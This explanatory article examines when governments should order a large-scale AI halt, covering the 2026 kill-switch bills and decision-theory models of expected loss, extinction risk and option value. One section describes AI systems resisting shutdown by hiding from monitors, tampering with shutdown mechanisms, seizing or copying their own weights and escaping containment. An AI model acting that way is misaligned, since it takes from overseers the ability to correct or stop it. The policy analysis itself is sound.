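# Deciding When to Halt AI at Scale When Delay May Be Irreversible

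## What a large-scale AI halt is and why waiting can close off recovery

A halt is an order that stops AI systems across a whole economy or sector. People discuss halts as a response to an emergency in which widely used systems might be heading for a catastrophe, the evidence is incomplete, and stopping the systems would be very expensive. Somebody then has to choose between ordering the halt at once and waiting for better evidence. A halt may not work as well later, because the recovery window, the period in which a halt could still prevent or reverse the catastrophe, could close while people are still studying the problem. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several conflicting rules for this choice.

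### What stops and what keeps running

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that computers load to answer requests. Engineers call this process inference. A halt ends inference, so chatbots stop replying, software agents stop mid-task, and a bank or hospital that has built its procedures around a model has to manage without it. The weights can stay in storage, so operators can restart the systems later. A halt might cover every large model in a country, or only those in one sector, such as payments or electricity.

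Public debate often confuses a large-scale halt with two other measures. Switching off one model is a much smaller step, in which a company withdraws a product and most customers move to a competitor's. A development pause stops the training or improvement of frontier models (the most capable ones) while existing systems keep running. A pause is less disruptive at first, since nobody loses a tool they already use, but it doesn't address dangers in systems already deployed. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused, but it is unclear how many of them would accept a halt. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, was also addressing the pace of development when he called for slower AI progress in September 2026.

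A large-scale halt also requires many organisations to act. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in November 2026, describes a kill switch as a way to quickly shut down a process that seems to be contributing to an ongoing harm. Refineries and chemical plants have such systems. An AI kill switch can work at several levels, including the chips, power supply, software and network, and someone other than the company that made the model may control a given level. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and block one internet address or cut the links between many. A large-scale halt is at the far end of that range. A government would have to order it, or the companies would have to agree on it, and then developers, cloud providers and network operators would each have to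 carry out a part.

How long a halt lasts depends on its purpose. If it is meant to give engineers time to find and repair a fault, it ends when they have repaired the fault or are satisfied that there was none. That could take days or many months.

### The kill-switch proposals of 2026

Lawmakers took up emergency shutdown in the second half of 2026, during and after a summer of "rogue" AI incidents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in July by California Democrat Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, sets out the mechanics in some detail. Under the bill, AI companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut a system down entirely. This would apply to companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing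 power behind the system would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order such a company to use any of these measures. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Defying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee in late November, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends.

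The trigger matters most for the timing of a halt. The Secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The term covers unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. It also covers interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment by the system from a monitor, and loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Incidents during structured testing do not count. An order could come before a catastrophe, because concealment or interference with a shutdown may do no damage in itself. But the bill does not set a probability of catastrophe that would justify an order, and requires only that the response be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Each order would go to the one company concerned and would have no stated duration. A halt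 across the economy would therefore take many orders, each based on its own incident.

Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican from New Jersey, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on September 24. His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as requiring AI developers to install a kill switch. In California, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on September 18 reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before. Experts will consider a shutoff and independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, but the order does not yet require anyone to build a shutoff. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive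 order* (2026) names four advisers, who will consider ideas including a mandatory emergency shutoff for frontier models.

The British government, by contrast, rejected calls for a kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported on September 14 in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The quotation in the headline points to one difficulty for any national scheme. A country that can stop its own systems is still exposed to those built in the United States.

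Supporters and critics of these measures agree that it is unclear when a shutdown is justified. Arguing for the bill, Lieu wrote that there are currently no defined risk thresholds, and "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". The bill would partly fill the gap between those extremes by requiring the Secretary to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its capabilities, but it would not set the thresholds. Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers have left unclear who decides on a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The House bill does say who decides and, for a single company, what can be shut off. It leaves open when a shutdown would do more good than harm, and a list of incidents cannot settle that without some view of what they imply about future danger.

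### How waiting closes the recovery window

A halt that would work today may fail next month, and the most direct reason is that the model may have been copied by then. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who obtains it and has enough computing power can run the model elsewhere. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's September 2026 article in Scientific American, explains that while a model runs only on its developer's servers, stopping it can be as simple as cutting the power or the network connection. But Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that the tools for containing a system work only while defenders know where it is running.

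Copies might reach unknown machines because the developer published the weights, a thief took them, or an AI agent copied itself. An order to the developer would then stop only the developer's own copy. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that if an agent escapes a contained environment without its operator noticing, stopping it may take a combination of broader interventions that require more coordination and cause more disruption. Even after people delete every copy they can find, they can't be sure they have found the last one.

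Dependence acts more slowly, mostly by increasing the harm a halt would do. Suppose hospitals give up their manual procedures and firms stop hiring people who could do the work without AI. A halt would then do more harm with each month of delay, and at some point it might itself kill people. Officials could believe the danger is real and still judge a halt too harmful to order, even though the technology had not changed. The U.S. House of Representatives bill allows for something like this. It would require the Secretary, in writing the rules, to consider the risk that a shutdown disrupts critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

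The systems may also resist being halted. A system that pursues a goal generally cannot achieve it while switched off, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown even if it is not hostile to anyone. A more capable system could do more to avoid shutdown, such as hiding what it is doing from monitors, tampering with the shutdown mechanism, or getting access to its own weights. The bill's definitions of an incident include all of these behaviours.

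An intervention could also come too late even if nothing resists it. The same bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the recovery window were a month long, half of it could pass before the government learned of the incident, in addition to any time the company took to notice it.

None of this establishes how long a halt would remain possible, and the opportunity would probably not end on a particular day. Copying, dependence and resistance would each gradually reduce the chance that a halt succeeds or the willingness to order one, and the people deciding would not see that decline clearly.

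### The two errors

Whoever decides can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a halt ordered when no catastrophe was coming, so people bear all the harm of the halt and prevent nothing. A missed catastrophe is a decision to continue, or to halt too late, when a catastrophe was coming.

For a given amount of evidence, reducing the risk of missing a catastrophe means accepting more false alarms. An official who halts AI at the first faint sign of danger will seldom miss a catastrophe but will order many unnecessary halts, while one who insists on near-proof will order few but will sometimes get that proof only when the catastrophe happens. More evidence can reduce both errors, which is the usual reason to wait, but gathering it takes time, and a halt may then come too late. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall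 that people would have to decide when to order a halt, possibly before they have all the information.

The errors also differ in how easily they can be recognized afterwards. If a failure to halt leads to catastrophe, everyone can see it. If no catastrophe follows a halt, critics can argue that there was never any danger and defenders can argue that the halt averted it, and it may be impossible to show who is right. A halt ordered in time can still fail, but this is neither error, since the decision may have been the best one available.

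### Expected loss, risk and deep uncertainty

To weigh the errors against each other, economists usually start from expected loss. For each choice, list the outcomes that could follow, multiply the loss in each outcome by its probability, and add up the results. If choice *a* brings a loss *L(a, s)* when the true state of the world is *s*, and *s* has probability *p(s)*, then

expected loss of *a* = sum over all *s* of *p(s)* × *L(a, s)*

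Suppose a homeowner faces a 2% chance of a flood that would do $50,000 of damage. The expected loss from doing nothing is $1,000. A flood barrier that always works costs $600, so by expected loss the homeowner should buy it, even though the money will most likely turn out to be wasted.

The homeowner can do this sum because flood records supply the 2%. Economists call this risk, meaning that people know the probabilities or can estimate them from many similar cases. The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Deep uncertainty means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them. An AI catastrophe is much closer to deep uncertainty than to risk, because there are no past cases to count and well-informed people disagree about both how one would happen and how likely it is.

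People disagree about what to do when there is little evidence for a probability. Some hold that a decision-maker can always put a number on their own degree of belief and should use it in the formula like any other probability. Others answer that such a number makes a guess look like a measurement, and they seek rules that do not need one.

### The worked example

An invented case lets us try every rule on the same numbers. These numbers illustrate how the rules work and are not measurements or estimates of the real danger. One unit is 1% of a year's world output, currently a little over $1 trillion.

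| Input | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Chance that systems now in use are heading for a catastrophe | 1% |
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | 1,000 units |
| Cost of a 90-day halt | 5 units |
| Chance that a halt ordered now prevents a coming catastrophe | 80% |
| Chance that a halt ordered in a month prevents it | 40% |
| Chance that a test due in a month gives a warning, if the danger is real | 90% |
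| Chance that the same test gives a warning, if the systems are safe | 10% |

The decision-maker can halt now, never halt, or wait a month for the test and then decide. "Heading for a catastrophe" means the catastrophe will happen unless a halt prevents it. Halting causes a loss of 5 units, whether or not the danger is real and whether it happens now or in a month. The test causes no loss.

A loss of 1,000 units equals ten years of world output. Anyone who has human extinction in mind may want a far larger figure, or may doubt that any finite figure is adequate. The halt costs 5 units, about a fifth of what the world produces in 90 days.

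The drop from 80% to 40% represents the recovery window closing as copies spread and systems become harder to stop. It doesn't include growing dependence, which would raise the 5 units over the month.

A mistaken warning from the test leads to a false alarm, meaning a needless halt, only if somebody acts on it. The 90% figure is the share of real dangers that the test catches, not the chance that a given warning is correct, which also depends on how rare real dangers are.

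## Weighing expected losses: halt when the risk outweighs the cost

Under cost-benefit analysis, a decision-maker orders a halt when halting has a lower expected loss than continuing, even if the danger is probably not real. Governments already use this method to set rules on road safety and air pollution. The case for applying it to AI starts from the fact that officials make this trade-off whether or not they calculate it. An official who declines to halt AI at a 1% risk of catastrophe has in effect judged that halting would do more than 1% as much harm as the catastrophe. Writing the numbers down lets other people see and dispute that judgement.

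The method also counts a death the same way whether a halt causes it or prevents it, so it has no built-in preference for acting or for leaving things alone. It keeps decisions consistent, too. A government that spends $50 million per life saved on one danger but refuses to spend $1 million per life on another could save more people for the same money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea a formal basis in the 1940s by proving that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility, where utility measures how good each outcome is for that person. Money is only a rough measure of utility, and the difference matters once a halt is expensive enough to ruin people.

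### The halt threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the systems are heading for a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it happens, *C* the cost of the halt and *e* the chance that the halt works. Continuing has an expected loss of *pL*. Halting costs *C* for certain and leaves a smaller expected loss of *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, because the halt may fail. Halting is better when

*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*

which simplifies to *C* < *peL*. The halt has to cost less than the loss it prevents on average. Solving for *p* gives the halt threshold, the probability above which halting has the lower expected loss:

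*p\** = *C* / (*eL*)

In the worked example the threshold is 5 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 0.625%. The assumed risk is 1%, so halting now is better than continuing.

| Choice | Loss if the systems are safe (99%) | Average loss if the danger is real (1%) | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt now | 5 | 205 | 7 |
| Never halt | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Halt in a month, whatever the test shows | 5 | 605 | 11 |

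The rule allows many false alarms. At a risk of exactly 0.625%, 159 of every 160 halts would be needless, but halting would still be no worse than continuing under a cost-benefit analysis.

Waiting a month doubles the threshold to 1.25%, because the halt then has only a 40% chance of working. An official who still believes the risk is 1% should then continue, even though halting a month earlier would have been right on the same belief. If the chance of success falls steadily over the month, continuing becomes the better choice after about three weeks, when that chance drops below 50% and the halt no longer prevents enough expected loss to cover its cost. Halting late without new evidence is the worst of the three choices, with an expected loss of 11 units. Halting after a warning from the test is a different option, because the warning changes the estimated risk.

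### How much risk justifies economic ruin

If the halt instead costs 50 units, or half a year's world output, the loss would be deeper than in any modern recession. The threshold rises to 6.25%, so officials following the rule would impose that loss even when the odds are almost 15 to 1 that nothing is wrong. Whether that is sensible depends mostly on the 1,000 units assumed for the catastrophe. Economists have a way of estimating such a figure when the catastrophe would kill people.

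Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that US agencies use values of about $10 million or more. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. US output per person is about $85,000 a year, so by this measure Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's GDP to remove a 1% risk of everyone dying.

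The same figures give a value for *L*. Ten million dollars is about 118 years of US output per person. If the ratio is the same in other countries, the death of everyone alive would be a loss of about 11,800 units, almost twelve times the figure in the worked example. This makes the thresholds much lower for a halt ordered now with an 80% chance of working.

| Cost of the halt | Threshold if *L* is 1,000 units | Threshold if *L* is 11,800 units |
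| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 units | 0.625% | 0.05% |
| 50 units (half a year's output) | 6.25% | 0.5% |
| 100 units (a full year's output) | 12.5% | 1.1% |

If the catastrophe is human extinction, a risk of about 1% is enough to justify losing a year of the world's output, even without counting people not yet born.

The arithmetic probably understates the harm of large economic sacrifices. Economists infer the value of a statistical life from the small sums people give up to reduce their risk of death, but giving up half of what they live on hurts far more than fifty times as much as giving up 1%. Jones allows for this in a model of spending on AI safety. His baseline assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1% in ten years' time, of which spending can remove at most half. A simple approximation puts the best level of spending at 40% of GDP a year, but the figure falls to 15.8% once the model accounts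 for each further cut in consumption hurting more than the last.

A similar correction applies to a ruinous halt. With the utility function Jones uses, losing half of one year's consumption is twice as bad as it would be if every dollar lost mattered as much as the first. The 50-unit halt should therefore count as 100 units, which doubles its threshold to 12.5% or 1.1%, depending on *L*. The threshold for the 5-unit halt hardly changes.

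Jones also makes a comparison with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back activity because of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At that rate, a 1% risk of death would justify giving up about 13% of a year's GDP, which is well below what the value-of-life calculation implies but still more than the 5-unit halt. Jones cautions that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The comparison is mainly evidence that a rich country will accept a deep recession to reduce a risk of this size.

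Jones's paper concerns spending on safety while AI development continues, so its percentages don't measure how much a halt would be worth. But effectiveness matters in the same way in both cases. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the scenarios tested, and the exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. A halt with a small *e* is likewise not worthwhile, however frightening the catastrophe, because it does little to reduce the risk.

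### Growth, longer lives and the price of stopping

Stopping AI may mean giving up benefits that nobody has yet received. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones considers how long society should run advanced AI if it raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction for each year that it runs.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI therefore costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and gains 10%, so society should go on. If the annual risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should stop at once. In general, stopping is right when

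*δv* > *g*

where *δ* is the annual risk, *v* the value of a year of life relative to consumption, and *g* the growth rate. As people grow richer they value their lives more and extra consumption less. This raises *v* until the gamble is no longer worth taking.

How soon society should halt the AI depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At a 1% annual risk, society should then run the AI for 40 years, with a one-in-three chance that people do not survive. If they do, they will be 55 times richer. Economists often assume stronger curvature. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, so wellbeing has an upper limit. Society should then stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

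So a technical assumption about the value of being rich changes the tolerable risk from 4% to 33%. No experiment can test that assumption for people 55 times richer than Americans are now, though Jones gives a reason to prefer the stronger curvature. In a second version of the model, society decides once whether to adopt AI permanently, and faces the whole extinction risk at that moment. If AI would bring infinite consumption, logarithmic utility makes any risk short of certain extinction acceptable, which Jones finds unappealing. With a coefficient of 2, the largest acceptable risk is about 7%, even with infinite consumption.

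Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than greater wealth does. At the same curvature, with growth of 10% and no effect on health, society should accept a one-time risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the limit rises to 29%. The model measures extra years of life in the same units as the lives at risk, so they do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

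Jones's first model assumes that growth stops when the AI stops, which makes stopping look worse than it is. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year without AI and lets the risk arrive over time. In the most affected case, the best period for running the AI falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that makes AI 5% or 10% safer. The pause helps only when the curvature is low and either society discounts the future lightly or the pause makes AI 10% safer. Otherwise, the harm from the delay outweighs the benefit of the extra safety.

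### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a paper on when to launch AI far more capable than people. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. Those people will die anyway, about 170,000 of them a day, but superintelligence might cure ageing. The paper compares a launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

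The simplest version is a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person alive has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

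or when *x* is below about 97%. The more general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. Most of the 97% comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom told a critic in the online discussion of the paper that the first figure does not mean a 97% risk is "acceptable", only that life expectancy rises under the stated assumptions.

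Launching later may be safer, so the paper next asks how long to wait. Suppose the risk starts at *p*₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*. The launch date that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

*t\** = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. The reasoning behind it is simple. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points of risk. But about 2.5% of people die in that year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of 2 points. The two nearly balance, and the best delay is only eight months.

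| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

When safety research makes little progress, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay. When research moves fast, it is finished soon and a long delay is unnecessary. The longest delays are therefore justified when the risk is high and progress is slow or moderate.

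The best delay is sensitive to how people value distant years. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table shows no delay. If people discount future years at 3% annually, the best delay becomes 29 years, because most of the 1,400 years are then worth very little. It shrinks to 4.4 years when Bostrom also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good and that people are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives.

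In other versions of the model, safety research speeds up once engineers can study the finished system. The best choice in most of these versions is to pause for a few months to a few years at that point, just before wide deployment. Bostrom does not derive a policy from these results, and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### What changes when future generations count

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Bostrom's paper deliberately excludes them, and many readers objected. Some added that people alive today want their children to have full lives and humanity to continue, and that a count of life-years leaves out both. Bostrom replied that this person-affecting view is only one part of a plausible ethics.

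Even a small concern for later generations can make the best delay much longer. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader who had rebuilt the model asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for those who come after. With a 20% risk falling by a tenth each year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch would drop from about 19% to about 6%. The people making this sacrifice could still expect to live about 1,000 years, so the model's short delays benefit existing people rather little and expose everyone after them to a much larger risk.

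Counting future people in the halt formula makes *L* larger and so lowers the threshold. Jones likewise adds their welfare to the value of the lives at stake. How much to add is a question for moral philosophy, and the answers vary enormously. If each future life counts as much as a present one, and humanity could last for millions of years, the present population would be a tiny part of the loss.

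Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. When society gives the future almost full weight and AI brings infinite consumption but no gain in lifespan, Jones finds that the acceptable risk is about 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because the model counts the benefit of longer lives for a huge number of future people. But this result assumes the only choice is between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If people could wait, make AI safer and still get the longer lives, a long future would be a strong reason to wait, since a few decades' delay would use up very little of it. Jones acknowledges that waiting for a lower risk may be better.

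Waiting is also dangerous, because other catastrophes could happen first. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the risk of deploying a superintelligent system with the protection it could give from threats such as engineered pandemics. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### From launch decisions to an emergency halt

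These models all concern whether to develop or launch AI, or how much to spend on making it safe. None covers an order to stop systems that hospitals and banks already use. The most important difference is how much benefit would be lost. The 97% figure comes from comparing launching superintelligence with never having it, whereas a 90-day halt would delay its benefits by 90 days.

Under Bostrom's assumptions, accepting a 97% risk of extinction can be better than giving up superintelligence forever, but a temporary halt can be justified when the risk is below 1%. Suppose, generously, that the systems now in use would give everyone a 1,400-year life if they turned out to be safe. About 0.6% of people would die during a 90-day halt and lose that chance. If the halt has an 80% chance of preventing extinction, it raises life expectancy whenever the risk is above about 0.75%.

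The low threshold in this calculation assumes that the halt will end. Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. A 5% chance of that would raise the threshold to nearly 7%. A credible plan for restarting the systems therefore lowers the risk needed to justify stopping them.

Before a launch, waiting is the cautious choice, and safety research improves the odds in the meantime. Once dangerous systems are running, waiting to halt them leaves people exposed while the time left to recover runs out. The long delays in Bostrom's table are therefore a reason to be patient about deploying a system, but not about halting one.

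Jones's value of life carries over more directly, but it applies to deaths a halt might cause as well as those it might prevent. A halt that disrupted medicine, food supplies or electricity would kill people. If it killed one person in 10,000 worldwide, or roughly 800,000 people, the same $10 million per life would add about 1.2 units to its cost. That would raise the threshold for the 5-unit halt from 0.625% to about 0.78%. A false alarm could also do harm that is harder to quantify. Bostrom points out that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may be less willing to pause again when it would help.

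### Losses without a limit

The formula works only if *L* is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, argued that it may not be. This can happen when a probability distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units, a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000, a 0.01% chance of losing 100,000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 10 units to the expected loss, and there are infinitely many of them, so the total has no limit.

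In *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change* (2009), Weitzman traces the fat tail to ignorance about how the system works. People have to estimate the chance of disaster from limited knowledge, and allowing for errors in the estimate raises the probability they assign to extreme outcomes. If nothing they know puts a believable upper limit on the damage, the expected loss may not be finite, even as knowledge improves. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

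This causes two problems when deciding whether to halt. First, as *L* grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero, so any suspicion would justify a halt, however large the losses from halting itself. Second, if *L* is infinite, a halt that works 80% of the time would still leave an infinite expected loss, because a fifth of an infinite loss is infinite. Halting and continuing would then have the same expected loss, and the rule would give no reason to prefer either.

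William Nordhaus, another leading climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters greatly, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. The expected loss is infinite only if the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme losses falls too slowly as the losses grow, and the possible damage has no limit.

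Later evidence from climate economics is mixed. *Testing the dismal theorem* examined whether estimates of the damage from carbon emissions had tails fat enough for the theorem to apply. Estimates from two of three widely used models did not support the theorem, while those from the third supported it when the discount rate was low. A wider set of published estimates gave it qualified support. No comparable body of damage estimates exists for AI, so nobody can run the same test.

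If only people now alive count, the possible loss has a natural ceiling. Jones's method values each life at a finite sum, which puts the loss of everyone at about 11,800 units. A person can reject that ceiling by giving weight to an unlimited number of future people, or by holding that some fates are worse than death without limit. Anyone who rejects it but still wants to use the formula has to choose another ceiling by judgement, and that choice largely determines the answer. At 100,000 units, the 5-unit halt becomes worthwhile at a risk of 0.00625%, or one in 16,000. Expert estimates of the danger from AI are far too imprecise to show whether the risk is above or below that threshold.

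## Halting early to keep the choice open

The halt formula compares stopping with continuing as though nobody would learn anything beyond today's evidence. But engineers will keep running tests, and officials benefit from still being able to act on the results. Economists studying dams and forests worked out how to measure this benefit in the 1970s. They call it quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open so that one can act on later information.

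One reason to halt early is that operators can restart a stopped system, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Economists call the general principle the irreversibility effect, meaning that the prospect of learning more should make a decision-maker more reluctant to take an irreversible step. The principle often holds, but not always. For AI, whether it holds depends mainly on how well a halt would work if officials ordered it later.

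### The model of Arrow, Fisher and Henry

In 1974 the American economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry in France, studied irreversible choices, such as developing a wild valley whose future value is unknown. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out the model in two periods. In each period the government can develop the valley or leave it wild, but a valley developed in the first period stays developed in the second. The government knows the benefits of the first period, but the benefits of the second depend on something it does not yet know, written *θ*, such as whether a plant in the valley will prove useful.

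Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the benefits in each period, with 0 for a wild valley and 1 for a developed one, and let E stand for the average over the possible values of *θ*. Developing at once leaves nothing to decide later, so its value is

*B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, *θ*)]

A government that leaves the valley wild and expects to learn nothing will choose, in the second period, whichever use looks better on average. Call the value of its position *U*, for uninformed:

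*U* = *B*₁(0) + max{ E[*B*₂(0, *θ*)], E[*B*₂(1, *θ*)] }

If it will discover *θ* before the second period, it can choose whichever use really is better. Call this value *I*, for informed:

*I* = *B*₁(0) + E[ max{ *B*₂(0, *θ*), *B*₂(1, *θ*) } ]

The quasi-option value is *I* − *U*. It can't be negative, because picking the best use in each case is at least as good as picking one use for all cases.

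Suppose the wild valley will be worth either 10 or 0 in the second period, with equal odds, and a developed valley will be worth 6. An uninformed government would develop in the second period and get 6. An informed one would get 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8. The quasi-option value is 2, so developing at once is worthwhile only if it brings at least 2 more in the first period than leaving the valley wild.

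This argument does not depend on a dislike of risk or on the research favouring the valley. Graham-Tomasi (1993) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the prospect of better research is a reason to conserve tropical forests, even though the research may find that they are worth less than people thought. The government can use either finding only if the forest is still there. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, says the adjustment requires all three of uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

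Fisher and Hanemann applied the method to a wild perennial relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit through better corn. On average, the future benefits of preservation were $0.763 billion, far below the $3.111 billion from development, but the quasi-option value was still $328 million. Development should therefore proceed immediately only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million. A planner who ignored the research would develop for any immediate gain, however small.

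Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguished quasi-option value from the ordinary value of information. Quasi-option value is the value of information if the government has left the valley wild. If developing at once is so profitable that the government will do it anyway, the research has no value for the decision, but the quasi-option value can still be positive.

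### Suspending AI while engineers test it

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned the idea into advice for regulators in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argues that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or how large it is, they should accept some loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. This is like buying a financial option, where an investor pays a fee for the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date, and loses the fee if the right turns out to be useless. The regulator's equivalent of the fee is whatever is lost by holding off while evidence comes in. That loss can be greater than the option is worth, so the principle doesn't justify every precaution.

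In the worked example, the option is a one-month suspension. Officials stop the systems at once, engineers run the test during the month, and officials then restart the systems or complete the 90-day halt. The first month costs a third of the 5 units, or 1.67, and completing the halt costs the other 3.33. We assume that the recovery window stops closing while the systems are off, so a completed halt still has an 80% chance of working, and that a suspension that ends after a month prevents nothing by itself.

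The test gives a warning in 10.8% of cases: 0.9% where the danger is real and 9.9% where the systems are safe. The expected loss from halting is therefore 1.67 + 10.8% × 3.33, or 2.03 units. If the danger is real, the test misses it 10% of the time, and all 1,000 units are lost. The other 90% of the time, officials complete the halt and the average loss is 200 units. The average loss when the danger is real is therefore 10% × 1,000 + 90% × 200, or 280 units. At a 1% risk, this adds 2.8 units to the expected loss.

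| Choice | Cost of halting | Average loss from catastrophe | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend, test, restart if the result is clear | 2.03 | 2.80 | 4.83 |
| Continue, test, halt after a warning | 0.54 | 6.40 | 6.94 |
| Full halt now | 5.00 | 2.00 | 7.00 |
| Never halt | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Suspending is slightly less safe than a full halt, because officials sometimes restart dangerous systems. It is also much cheaper, because the test clears the systems about nine times in ten, and officials then avoid two-thirds of the cost. Suspending is better than letting the systems run during the test at any risk above about 0.42%, which is lower than the 0.625% threshold for a full 90-day halt.

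This assumes that engineers can test systems that are switched off. The economist Joshua Gans has analysed the possibility that people learn about the dangers only by using AI. In that case, officials would learn nothing from a suspension and would have to choose between a full halt, at 7 units, and continuing while they test, which is very slightly better at 6.94.

### Two measures of an option's value

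Quasi-option value, the measure from Arrow, Fisher, Hanemann and Henry, is easy to confuse with what business economists call "option value". In the 1990s Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised a method that treats an investment like a financial option, which a firm can exercise now or later. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) compares the two measures. Quasi-option value is what a decision-maker who has postponed gains from learning, whereas the Dixit-Pindyck value is the net gain from being able to postpone when the decision-maker will learn.

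One of Traeger's examples shows the difference. A project costs 1 and will pay either 4 or nothing, with equal odds, so starting now brings an expected profit of 1. A firm that waits will learn the payoff before deciding and invest only if it is 4. It then earns 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. If the firm values money next period at 90% of money now, that is worth 1.35 today, and the firm should wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the gain over starting now, 0.35.

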